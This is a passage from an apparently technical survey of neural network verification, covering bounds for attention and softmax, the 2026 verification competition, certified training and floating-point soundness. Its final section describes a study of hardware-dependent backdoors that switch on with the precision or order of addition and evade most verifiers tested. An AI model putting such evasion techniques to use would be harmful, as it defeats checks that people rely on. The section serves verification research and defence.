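where γ and β are fixed, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries. Unlike the constants in batch normalisation, μ and σ change with the input. The verifier therefore has to bound a quotient whose top and bottom depend on the same values, and if its lower bound on σ is close to zero, the result becomes enormous. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) limit the damage with an identity: the squares of the d normalised entries always add up to d, so before rescaling none of them can exceed √(d − 1). In GPT-2 small, a language model with 768 entries per vector, that limit is about 27.7. It is always valid but loose, since the entries have a root mean square of 1.

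Recurrent networks process a sequence step by step and feed part of their output back in. For a sequence of fixed length, a verifier can unroll the loop into an ordinary deep network, but the bounds it computes get looser with each step. The common designs, LSTM and GRU, also contain gates that multiply one variable by another. *NLP Verification* (2024) describes an early method, POPQORN, that encloses these nonlinear parts in linear bounds.

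Verifying graph networks requires little new mathematics, because each node adds up values from its neighbours, and this sum is linear as long as the graph is fixed. NNV3 computes the sum exactly for common designs and relaxes only the ReLUs.

### Multiplying two variables

Attention is the central operation of a transformer, and it multiplies variables by each other. The network turns each token, which is a piece of a word or a patch of an image, into three vectors called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key, entry by entry, and adds the products to get a score. A function called softmax converts the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the value vectors. The verifier therefore has to bound products of variables both before and after softmax.

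Take a single product p = xy, with x between l₁ and u₁ and y between l₂ and u₂. Neither x − l₁ nor y − l₂ can be negative, so (x − l₁)(y − l₂) ≥ 0. Multiplying this out gives the first of four inequalities, and the other pairs of limits give the rest:

p ≥ l₁y + l₂x − l₁l₂

p ≥ u₁y + u₂x − u₁u₂

p ≤ u₁y + l₂x − u₁l₂

p ≤ l₁y + u₂x − l₁u₂

These are the McCormick inequalities. They describe the smallest convex shape that contains the product, just as the triangle does for ReLU.

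If x and y both range from −1 to 1, the lower bounds on their product p are −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1, and the upper bounds are y − x + 1 and x − y + 1. At x = y = 0 the product is 0, but these inequalities allow anything from −1 to 1. They also don't account for any connection between x and y. If x and y are the same variable, p is a square and cannot be negative, but the inequalities still allow −1.

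The largest error in either direction is a quarter of the product of the two widths. This is very small for narrow ranges, but attention adds up many products. A score in GPT-2 small is the sum of 64 products, divided by 8. If every query and key entry can move by r in either direction, the score can be off by up to 8r², which is 0.08 for r = 0.1 and 8 for r = 1. Softmax then exponentiates the scores, so an error of 8 changes the result of the exponential by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. This is why transformer bounds can be useful on very small regions but too loose to use on slightly larger ones.

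Some of this loss is avoidable. Zhang and colleagues represent each score as a quadratic polynomial in the inputs, which preserves the connection between query and key. On a small transformer with 16 entries per vector, they tried to prove that the token with the most attention stays the same throughout the region. Their success rate was 7.5 to more than 40 percentage points higher, depending on the radius, than that of CROWN as implemented in auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for α,β-CROWN. The polynomial is exact only if no layer normalisation comes before the multiplication. That holds in the first layer of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, but GPT-2 normalises first, so it needs an extra error term.

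Softmax turns scores a₁, …, aₙ into weights

sⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ)),

which always add up to 1. A verifier that bounds each weight separately loses this fact. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three weights, which lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, the first two could both be 0.5, so the verifier cannot prove that the first token gets the most attention. But the first and third weights together take up at least 0.7, which leaves at most 0.3 for the second.

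*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact maximum of the weighted average when each score has its own interval. Raising a token's score pulls the average towards that token's value, so the average is largest when the tokens with values above some threshold have their highest scores and the others have their lowest. With n tokens, there are 2ⁿ ways to set each score to its highest or lowest, but sorting the tokens by value leaves only about n to check. The result is exact if the scores can vary independently within their intervals. In a real network they all depend on the same input, so the bound is still somewhat loose.

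### Benchmarks that fit the tools

Several benchmark designers have adapted their networks to these difficulties. The clearest case in the 2026 competition is two vision transformers that classify small colour photographs. They have two and three layers and at most 76,000 parameters each, while the standard base model has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters. The designers, from the α,β-CROWN team, also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which eliminates the troublesome quotient. The two networks classify 60% and 62% of unaltered images correctly.

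The same team supplied a version of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors. It has a much smaller backbone, the part that extracts features, and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels instead of the 416 by 416 normally used with the original YOLOv2. The network proposes 845 boxes per image, and the property requires it to keep detecting the same object with enough confidence in at least one of them. The property applies to the network's raw output, before the usual step that discards overlapping boxes.

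Other benchmark designers changed the system around the network. A learned index is a database component that predicts where a record is stored. The original design is a tree of networks in which the first network's prediction determines which one runs next. The benchmark designers instead trained one larger network to do the whole job. Their explanation, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, is that this switch is inconvenient or unsupported in verifiers. In a benchmark on the stability of a neural controller for a quadrotor drone, the designers avoided trigonometric functions by replacing the drone's equations of motion with a shallow ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof applies to this approximation, and someone still has to bound the difference between the approximation and the drone.

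These sets do not show that verifiers can handle vision transformers and YOLO as companies use them. Simplifying a benchmark is reasonable when verifiers could not otherwise handle it, but a company with a finished detector would have to make similar changes to its product and then check that the product still worked.

Some benchmarks did not need such changes. The competition also includes the standard VGG-16 image classifier, with all 138 million parameters, and a residual network almost identical to the widely used ResNet-18. Both consist mainly of convolutions and ReLUs, for which good bounds exist. A network's operations seem to matter more than its size when a tool reads and bounds it.

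### How much the tools now cover

The tools nevertheless support a much wider range of architectures than they used to, in large part because of auto_LiRPA. It treats a network as a graph of operations, has a bounding rule for each operation, and combines the rules automatically in the order the network requires, much as training software does for derivatives. The library covers convolutional, residual and recurrent networks as well as transformers, and its functions include sigmoid, tanh, sine and cosine. An unusual architecture therefore needs new rules only for operations the library doesn't already cover.

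The competition entries show how far this has gone. There were 30 sets of benchmarks in 2026, and each team chose which ones to enter:

| Tools | Benchmark sets entered |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, n2v, PyRAT, SuperSimple, Vibecheck | 30 |
| NeuralSAT, NNV | 24 |
| CORA | 19 |
| Agate | 17 |
| ACT | 14 |
| nnenum | 12 |
| Bright, SobolBox | 11 |

NeuralSAT and NNV entered every set in the regular track, which consists of the sets that at least half of the participants voted for and includes the vision transformers and YOLO. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, has broadened quickly. It entered only 9 of 25 sets a year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). nnenum entered the same 12 sets in both years.

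Adding support for an architecture may also take less work than it once did. Two developers built the tool Vibecheck over two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. They entered it in every part of the competition, and it came second overall.

Only four benchmark sets had entries from all thirteen tools, and all four consist of fully connected ReLU networks. Of the six tools with the fewest entries, none entered YOLO or the binarised traffic sign networks, and only ACT entered the vision transformers.

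Entering a set is also weak evidence that a tool can prove anything about it. Even the minimal SuperSimple entered all 30 sets, because auto_LiRPA supplies its bounds. nnenum, a tool for ReLU networks, entered an image-generation set that includes some vision transformers. NNV entered the vision transformer set, although Tumlin and colleagues write that NNV3 does not yet handle attention. A tool can still search for counterexamples in a network whose architecture it does not support, and NNV has another option that does not depend on the architecture.

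This option is a probabilistic mode that runs the network on thousands of samples and estimates a region for its outputs. Tumlin and colleagues tried it on three of the 72 YOLO properties. With 9,230 samples per property, it took about two minutes each to report that all three hold. The guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, a new input drawn from the same distribution has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output in the region. That may be enough for random noise, but an attacker can search for inputs whose outputs fall outside the region.

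NNV3 adds sound bounds for graph and video networks. Its developers tested the graph bounds on networks that predict voltages in a standard 24-node power grid model, using ten cases for each of three designs. The video test used four-frame clips of handwritten digits. NNV3 proved 7 of 10 clips robust at each of three radii up to 3/255, averaging less than 40 seconds per clip, and left the other three undecided. Tumlin and colleagues describe the graph test as a feasibility demonstration, and that description seems to fit the video test too.

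They also list which architectures 16 verification tools support. Fourteen of the tools handle fully connected networks, and twelve handle convolutional ones, one of them only partly. Only three handle recurrent networks, and three handle graph networks, one of them only partly. The tools with the broadest coverage can read and compute bounds for most common architectures, but a company that depends on a narrower tool may find that its network is unsupported.

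Research on faster bounds also still focuses mostly on older architectures. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents faster implementations of eight bounding methods and evaluates them on 44 networks. The smallest are fully connected, and the largest, which are convolutional or residual, have millions of neurons.

### Networks built to be verified

Developers can also approach the problem from the other side and choose a network that is easy to verify. Two-level lattice networks are the extreme case. Such a network computes

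f(x) = max over j of ( min over i in Sⱼ of ℓᵢ(x) ),

where each ℓᵢ is a linear function and each Sⱼ is a group of them. In words, it takes the smallest value within each group and then the largest of those minima.

Suppose the property is f(x) ≤ c. A counterexample exists exactly when all the linear functions in some group exceed c at the same input. Checking one group takes one linear program, so a network with 64 groups needs 64 linear programs and no branching.

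The property f(x) ≥ c is harder to verify, because a counterexample has to bring every group below c at once. With two inputs it is still manageable. The lines ℓᵢ(x) = c divide the plane into regions, and within each region the same functions lie above c. Sixty-four lines create at most 2,081 regions, so a verifier can check them all. The number of regions grows quickly with more inputs, but for a fixed number of inputs it grows only polynomially with the number of functions.

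The competition includes networks of this kind with up to 64 linear functions of two inputs. Their designer, James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, proposed them as a way to compare specialised algorithms with general verifiers. Ferlez had to convert the networks to fully connected form because many general verifiers accept only that. The largest converted networks have 67 million parameters, most of which are zero. A specialised algorithm works directly with the 64 linear functions, while a general verifier has to work with the converted network.

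In exchange for this speed, the developer has to commit to the form before training. Converting an existing deep network is rarely an option, because it may contain far too many linear pieces to list. The competition's networks are also randomly generated, so they don't show how well the form performs on a real task.

Less drastic design choices are probably more useful in practice, such as using ReLU instead of tanh, average pooling instead of max-pooling, or batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. Each removes a relaxation or replaces it with a better one, though it may reduce accuracy. Teams that start from a pretrained transformer mostly can't make these choices.

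### What has been proved about language models

Language models combine attention, softmax and layer normalisation, often in dozens of layers. Their inputs are also discrete. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, too many for any tool to check one by one. Verifiers instead try to prove a property for a whole region of embeddings, the vectors that represent words or sentences inside the model.

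All thirteen tools entered the competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, but the proofs cover only small classifiers, not the language model that produces their inputs. That model, Sentence-BERT, converts each sentence into a vector, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters processes a 30-dimensional version of it. One classifier detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and another deals with medical questions. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated rewordings and drew the smallest box around their vectors. The property to verify is that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

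Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verified parts of an actual language model, mainly GPT-2. Researchers who want to understand such models often train a simpler network to stand in for one part, with neurons whose meaning people can describe. To check whether the replacement stays close to the original when someone rewords the input, Ladner and Althoff subtracted one network from the other and used a verifier to find an upper bound δ on the difference within a region of inputs.

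For one type of replacement, the proven δ at layer 1 was below 1, which is about as much as rewording itself changes the model's internal values. The results were worse in later layers. Loose bounds were not the only reason, since attacks also found larger differences there. Retraining the replacement at layer 6 with verification in mind reduced the proven δ by about 90%.

These proofs do not yet verify GPT-2 as a whole. Ladner and Althoff built the region for each layer from sampled inputs, because bounds carried through from the first layer often become too loose to be useful. To connect the layers, they would have to show that each verified region contains everything the previous block can output, but at layer 6 the region was about five times too small.

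Zhang and colleagues studied two attention heads in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. Earlier research had identified both heads as detectors of repeated words. For 60 sentences with a repeated name, they tried to prove that the token receiving the most attention stays the same when every entry of every embedding changes by up to ε. At ε = 0.0005, they proved this for all 60 sentences with one head but for only one sentence with the other. At ε = 0.002, the proof failed for both heads.

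They also report results for the whole model, the first at this size as far as they know. They estimated part of the error from samples and doubled the estimate for safety. It can still be too low, so the results are good evidence but not strict proofs. They found no counterexamples in 450 checks on GPT-2 and BERT-tiny. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. Attacks failed to disprove the property in 91% of cases.

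The regions in these experiments are also very small. According to Zhang and colleagues' calibration, an ε between 0.001 and 0.002 is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The region therefore contains no real text except the original sentence, and the certificate does not cover replacing even one word.

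## What counts as scale: parameters, inputs and the region checked

The size of the largest network a tool has verified is a poor measure of what the tool can do. The largest network in the competition's regular track is VGG-16, with 138 million parameters. In 2026 the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, either proved the property or found a counterexample in all 18 VGG-16 instances, and PyRAT did so in 15. But on the quadrotor controller benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues list at 275 parameters, PyRAT found eight counterexamples and proved none of the 68 true properties, with about half a minute for each.

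### Five quantities

Scale can refer to any of five quantities:

- the number of parameters, which sets the memory and arithmetic for one pass of bound computation,
- the number of unstable neurons, which limits how many cases a complete search may have to examine,
- the input dimension, meaning the number of input values that can vary,
- the perturbation radius or, for properties like those of ACAS Xu, the width of the input region, and
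- the number of properties to prove.

The work grows at very different rates depending on which quantity increases. Doubling the number of properties doubles the total work, and doubling the number of parameters makes each pass take at most a few times as much computation. Doubling the number of unstable neurons squares the worst-case number of cases. The quantities also interact, since a wider region makes more neurons unstable.

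Results from the 2026 regular track show how little the parameter count predicts:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Instances | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 15 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 | 19 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 119 |
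| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 70 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 8 |

Architecture explains part of the difference, as with the vision transformers. But the CIFAR-100 classifiers use convolutions and ReLUs, as VGG-16 does, and have less than 3% of its parameters.

One benchmark isolates the effect of unstable neurons. ReluSplitter, from the developers of NeuralSAT, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function with fewer stable neurons. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is stable and simply outputs z. But z also equals

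2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z),

and both of these ReLUs are unstable. At z = 2, the triangle relaxation allows each of them any value from 0 to 0.5, so the relaxed result ranges from 1.5 to 2.5, whereas the bound on the original neuron was exact. The benchmark mixes original networks with rewritten ones. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 instances, PyRAT settled 94, and SuperSimple, which never splits into cases, settled 52.

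### VGG-16, from one pixel to all of them

The VGG-16 properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, three for each pixel of a 224 by 224 image. All 18 properties hold. α,β-CROWN proved the first 15 in 9 to 26 seconds each. The last three took 1,051 to 1,103 seconds each, close to the average time limit of 20 minutes. Vibecheck proved one of these three, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved none. No other tool settled any of the 18.

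The slow instances are probably those in which the most pixels vary, although the benchmark's description gives only the range and not the number for each instance. A one-pixel change is easy to verify because most neurons never come close to switching sign. Each neuron in VGG-16's first layer takes input from a 3 by 3 patch of the image, so one pixel can influence only 9 positions in each of 64 channels, or 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The affected area grows from layer to layer, but the effect of a small change to one pixel also gets diluted.

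The parameter count of VGG-16 is also misleading because most of the parameters are in layers with few ReLUs. The three fully connected layers at the end have roughly 90% of the network's 138 million parameters but only about 8,000 of its 13.6 million ReLUs. The other ReLUs, more than 99.9% of the total, are in the convolutional layers, which reuse the same few weights across the image.

### Image generators with five inputs

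The image generators come from a research group at Stony Brook University. Each produces a camera image, 32 or 64 pixels wide, of a vehicle at a requested distance. Its inputs are the distance and four random numbers that control the surroundings. A second network then estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier treats the two as one network. The property to be verified is that if the requested distance and the random numbers stay within small ranges, the estimate stays within a slightly wider range around the requested distance.

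The largest of these networks has 68 million parameters and computes thousands of pixel values as an intermediate step. But only five input numbers vary, so a verifier can split their ranges. Halving each range once gives 32 boxes, whereas halving each of the 3,072 input ranges of a CIFAR-100 classifier would give about 10⁹²⁵.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 of the 21 instances, with 12 counterexamples and 8 proofs. Four tools, NNV, CORA, n2v and nnenum, found counterexamples here but proved nothing. Low dimension also helps tools that only sample. SobolBox agreed with the winners on all 32 lattice networks, whose inputs are two-dimensional, though its "proved" is not a proof.

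High input dimension is much less of an obstacle to finding violations than to proving that none exist. The largest inputs in the 2026 competition belong to a Collins Aerospace network in the extended track, which has about 1.2 million input values that can vary. Four tools settled all six instances by finding a counterexample to each.

### Very small regions

MetaRoom shows that verifiers can handle larger networks when the region checked is small. Its 100 networks have up to 7.4 million parameters and recognise objects in indoor scenes, and the property to check is that the label stays the same when the camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright each settled 99 of the 100 instances. The movements are about a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or a rotation of about 0.00025 degrees, which is less than a robot's camera moves when the robot is standing still.

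Even when a tool has verified a network with several million parameters, the region checked may be of almost no practical interest. A large radius can also be misleading, because a network trained for it may be easier to verify than one trained for a small radius.

### How the competition works

Entrants submit a tool with scripts that install and run it. The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Entrants choose one of three types of machine. One type has 64 processor cores and no graphics processor, and the other two have one graphics processor each. Ten of the thirteen tools in 2026 used the same type of machine, which has a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory.

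The proposer of a benchmark sets its time limits, which should total no more than six hours. This allows, for example, six instances of an hour each or 200 instances of 100 seconds each. Two of the 24 regular benchmarks exceeded the six hours, at 11.5 and 15 hours. Answering before the time limit earns no extra credit.

The organisers score each tool on a benchmark as a percentage of the best tool's points, so the best tool always gets 100. This gives a benchmark with 12 instances the same weight as one with 1,080. A tool can also score 100 with a weak result. On the binarised traffic sign networks, α,β-CROWN scored 100 by finding counterexamples in 36 of 45 instances, and no tool proved any property.

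The results for the regular track were:

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Settled (of 3,373) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 |
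| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 1,558 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 1,378 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 559 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 254 |

The scoring favours tools that enter many benchmarks. Bright settled more instances than NNV or CORA but ranked below both because it entered only 11. Some tools also lost many points for wrong answers, but the organisers can catch a false "proved" only if another tool produces a counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, many of them in about a second, while the next best tool reported 123. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full points.

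### What a 94% solved rate means

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the instances. The minimal SuperSimple, running on an ordinary processor, settled 46%. Most of the gap is in the proofs. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Someone who mainly wants to find faults can get most of the way with a very simple tool, at least on networks like these.

The small sentence classifiers of the safeNLP benchmark supply 1,080 of the 3,373 instances. Without them, α,β-CROWN's share drops slightly, to 91%, but SuperSimple's falls to 32%.

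The instances are also not a sample of what industry would like to verify. Tool makers vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, and at least 13 of its 24 benchmarks come from people who also entered a tool, including seven from the α,β-CROWN team. A problem that no current tool can read or bound is unlikely to be proposed, and even less likely to get enough votes.

The α,β-CROWN team made the CIFAR-100 and vision transformer benchmarks harder by removing every instance that basic bound propagation could already prove. The solved rates for these networks would be higher on a random selection of images. The time limits are also strict, averaging 141 seconds per instance, while a company with one important component could let a verifier run for days.

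The 94% is best read as a comparison between tools, on problems that the tool makers consider worth attempting, with a few minutes allowed per problem. It is not an estimate of the chance that a verifier will succeed on a given industrial component. To estimate that chance, a developer would have to compare the component with the benchmarks on all five quantities, including the number of unstable neurons, which is unknown until someone computes bounds for that component's network and region.

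### Certified training and its price

Developers who control the training can use certified training to reduce the number of unstable neurons in advance. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training images. Certified training takes a box of radius ε around each image, computes bounds on the outputs over the whole box, and lowers the loss for the worst outputs that the bounds allow. The bounds are usually intervals because they have to be computed millions of times. This produces weights for which even this crude method gives a useful answer.

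Pure interval training restricts a network severely, since the intervals overstate what can go wrong and the network has to compensate for errors that it would never make. MTL-IBP, a more recent method, therefore mixes two losses:

loss = (1 − w) · (loss on the worst input an attack finds) + w · (loss on the worst output the bounds allow)

With w = 0, this is training on adversarial examples, which produces accurate networks that are hard to verify. With w = 1, it is pure interval training. Values in between trade accuracy against ease of verification.

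Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, who also built SuperSimple, used MTL-IBP to train six convolutional image classifiers and then tried to verify them completely. There were three combinations of dataset and radius, each with a standard network, CNN-7, and a wider version of it. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small colour photographs and TinyImageNet has 200. For each network, α,β-CROWN attempted 10,000 local robustness properties, one per test image, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues give the results:

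| Dataset and radius | Correct on unaltered images (standard / wide) | Correct and proved robust (standard / wide) | Time-outs (standard / wide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% / 85.37% | 66.04% / 60.28% | 658 / 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% / 57.74% | 35.49% / 34.60% | 134 / 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% / 41.89% | 27.81% / 28.35% | 236 / 401 |

Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and is proved robust on. Ordinary classifiers exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and certified training at a radius of 2/255 lowers that by ten percentage points or more. At 8/255, a change that people barely notice, the results would be too poor for most products, because the networks mislabel more than 40% of unaltered images and the proofs cover about a third of the test set.

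The larger radius nevertheless produced far fewer time-outs, probably because training for 8/255 has to suppress many more unstable neurons, which also causes the large loss of accuracy. The networks that kept most of their accuracy were the hardest to verify.

Of the 60,000 attempts, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, these took about 832 hours, or nearly 35 days on one machine, and produced no answers. The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, where 14.33% of the attempts timed out, accounts for 398 of those hours. By comparison, the time limits for the whole regular track of the competition add up to 132 hours per tool. The 832 hours do not include the time taken by successful runs.

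Because of the time-outs, these results also don't show whether the wide or the standard CIFAR-10 network is more robust at 2/255. The wide network would be robust on 74.6% of the test set if all the undecided images turned out to be robust, and on 60.3% if none did. For the standard network, which has the better certified accuracy, the range is 66.0% to 72.6%. Kaulen argues that progress in certified training has limited practical value as long as verifiers cannot establish the resulting guarantees with reasonable effort, and the overlap between these two ranges supports his argument.

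A benchmark of this kind needs 10,000 proofs per network. A 14% time-out rate would be manageable for someone with 20 properties, who could give the three difficult ones a week. With 10,000 properties, about 1,400 would time out, and they would use the largest share of the compute budget.

Kaulen drew 60 instances from the study for the competition, ten per network. Of each ten, three had timed out and three had taken more than 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but proved nothing, even though the networks' training was meant to make proofs easier.

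### Attempts to go further

Most of the recent speedups come from running more of the search in parallel. A single batch in α,β-CROWN can now hold up to hundreds of thousands of open cases. In the worst case, though, each unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, so a thousandfold speedup makes room for only about ten more unstable neurons (2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000).

Batching also changes what takes up most of the memory, because α-CROWN needs a separate set of slopes for every case in the batch. On a digit classifier with 256 neurons per layer, Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the weights took up about 1.5 megabytes, while the slopes for a batch of 4,096 cases took up about 1.5 gigabytes.

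The same study tested splitting the computation across two graphics processors. One method, which divides both the weights and the matrices used in bound propagation, cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes on a test network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. That network has more than a billion parameters, nearly eight times as many as VGG-16, but the experiment measured memory use and did not try to prove any useful property of the network. On deeper networks, this method produces the very loose bounds that made proofs impossible for the six-layer classifier.

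The other method stores half the weights on each processor and assembles a layer's full weights only while computing that layer. The bounds are identical to those from one processor. On wide networks, it reduced peak memory by 34–39% when the verifier did not use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases. With branch and bound, it saved no memory, and use rose slightly on the digit classifier, from 1,537 to 1,541 megabytes per processor. Both methods therefore help with the number of parameters, which rarely limits a complete verifier. Vorobyov and Ilyushin reach much the same conclusion and name dividing the slopes as the next step.

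Clip-and-Verify, which the α,β-CROWN team added in 2025, reduces the region instead. It uses a bound that failed to prove the property to rule out part of the input region. The network with two neurons shows how this can work. Linear bound propagation gave y ≤ x₁ + 2, which was not enough to prove y ≤ 2.5. But it does imply that any counterexample must have x₁ above 0.5, so the verifier can discard three quarters of the box. In the part that remains, z₁ and z₂ lie between −0.5 and 2, and the tighter upper lines give

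y ≤ 0.8(z₁ + 0.5) + 0.8(z₂ + 0.5) = 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This proves the property without splitting. The smaller region also stabilises neurons, so the technique reduces the number of cases as well as the width of the region. The team reports in Kaulen and colleagues that the technique cut problem size and running time by more than half when verifying the stability of neural controllers.

Assume-guarantee reasoning cuts the network itself into parts. The verifier chooses a region for the values at the cut, then proves that the first part never leaves this region and that the second part satisfies the property everywhere inside it. If each part has 50 unstable neurons, the worst case falls from 2¹⁰⁰ sign patterns to 2 × 2⁵⁰. Each problem has fewer layers and fewer unstable neurons, but the input dimension can grow. Cutting an ACAS Xu network in the middle gives one problem with 5 inputs and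 another with 50. The region at the cut also has to be large enough for the first proof and small enough for the second, and the attempt to connect the layers of GPT-2 failed on this requirement.

None of these techniques reduces the number of properties. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, observe that verification in practice often consists of many similar questions about the same network. To find the largest safe radius around an image, for example, a user tries one radius after another, and most verifiers start from scratch each time.

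One method stores the combinations of neuron signs that the verifier has found cannot lead to a counterexample. A logic solver checks each new case against these combinations and skips it if it matches. A combination ruled out within a radius of 0.1 is also ruled out within 0.05, because the smaller box lies inside the larger one. This doesn't hold in the other direction, so a search that moves to a larger radius has to discard the combinations it stored at the smaller one.

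In the verifier Marabou, this gave speedups of up to 1.9 times on three tasks: finding the safe radius, verifying a property by splitting the inputs, and finding a smallest set of input features that fixes the network's decision. The method requires one region to lie inside another, so it would not help with the 10,000 separate images in Kaulen's study, whose boxes are not nested.

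## What a proof covers once the network is deployed

When a verifier reports "proved", a developer might take the verdict to mean any of these:

- the network has the property as a mathematical function on real numbers,
- the verifier's code made no mistake in proving it, or
- the program that runs in the aircraft or the car has the property.

Most verifiers are designed to prove only the claim about the mathematical function, and the proof is reliable only if the verifier's code is correct. The claim about the running program needs a separate argument because computers use finite-precision arithmetic rather than exact real numbers.

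### Rounding and the order of addition

Networks usually run in single precision, a 32-bit number format that keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but the next one it can represent is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore changes nothing, and the order of a sum matters:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

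In double precision, which uses 64 bits, both lines give 1.

A neuron may add up thousands of products. The order of the additions depends on the software library, the processor and the number of inputs the network handles at once. When many additions run in parallel, the order can change from one run to the next.

Most rounding errors are far smaller than 1, but even a small one can make a property that was proved in exact arithmetic false for the deployed program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x/(|x| + 1), a substitute for the sigmoid that takes less computation. In exact arithmetic this function never decreases, but in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

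Such tiny differences matter only when an output is very close to the property's limit. Manino and colleagues translated some competition networks into C and re-ran the known counterexamples for 208 violated properties. 206 of the properties were still violated, so the program rarely gave a different result from the mathematical network. Because the test covered only violated properties, it does not show how many proofs would fail for the program.

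### Backdoors that depend on the hardware

*No Soundness in the Real World* shows that someone can deliberately make the difference large. The paper adds a few neurons to an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits. Their output depends on how the machine adds numbers, and it switches on a backdoor that changes the predicted label. The paper describes five such networks. In two of them the backdoor depends on the precision of the arithmetic, and in the other three on the order of addition.

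The networks classify 98.11% of test images correctly when the backdoor is off and 0.11% when it is on. One of them, run with the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

The study then ran eight verifiers, including β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN (both part of α,β-CROWN), on 100 test images. All eight caught the easiest order-based backdoor, and four caught the next one, which the study attributes to luck. None caught the hardest order-based backdoor or the precision-based one. The hardest order-based backdoor never switched on in any of the eight environments tested, so whether missing it counts as a failure is debatable. The study argues that it does, because nobody can list every order of addition that a complex system might use. The precision-based backdoors did switch on, each at a precision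 that the verifier was not using.

Many verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval always contains the exact result. The deployed network's output can still fall outside that interval if the machine adds numbers in a different order. For example, a verifier that computes (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 makes no rounding error and returns the interval [1, 1], but a machine that computes (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 in 32-bit floating point outputs 0.

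PyRAT's developers state that their tool maintains floating-point soundness on ordinary processors (Ladner and colleagues). In most tools, such a claim means that the bounds enclose the mathematical network's output despite the verifier's rounding. That is valuable, but it does not cover a deployed network that adds numbers in a different order. The claim also does not cover graphics processors, which PyRAT uses for large networks. *No Soundness in the Real World* did not test PyRAT.

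Interval bounds cover the deployed network if the verifier adds numbers in the same order as the deployed program and uses the same precision and rounding. The study therefore recommends verifying a network for one particular deployment, preferably one that always adds in the same order, but it offers no tool for this. If the order is unknown, the verifier would need to find the order that gives the most extreme result, which the study conjectures is NP-hard.

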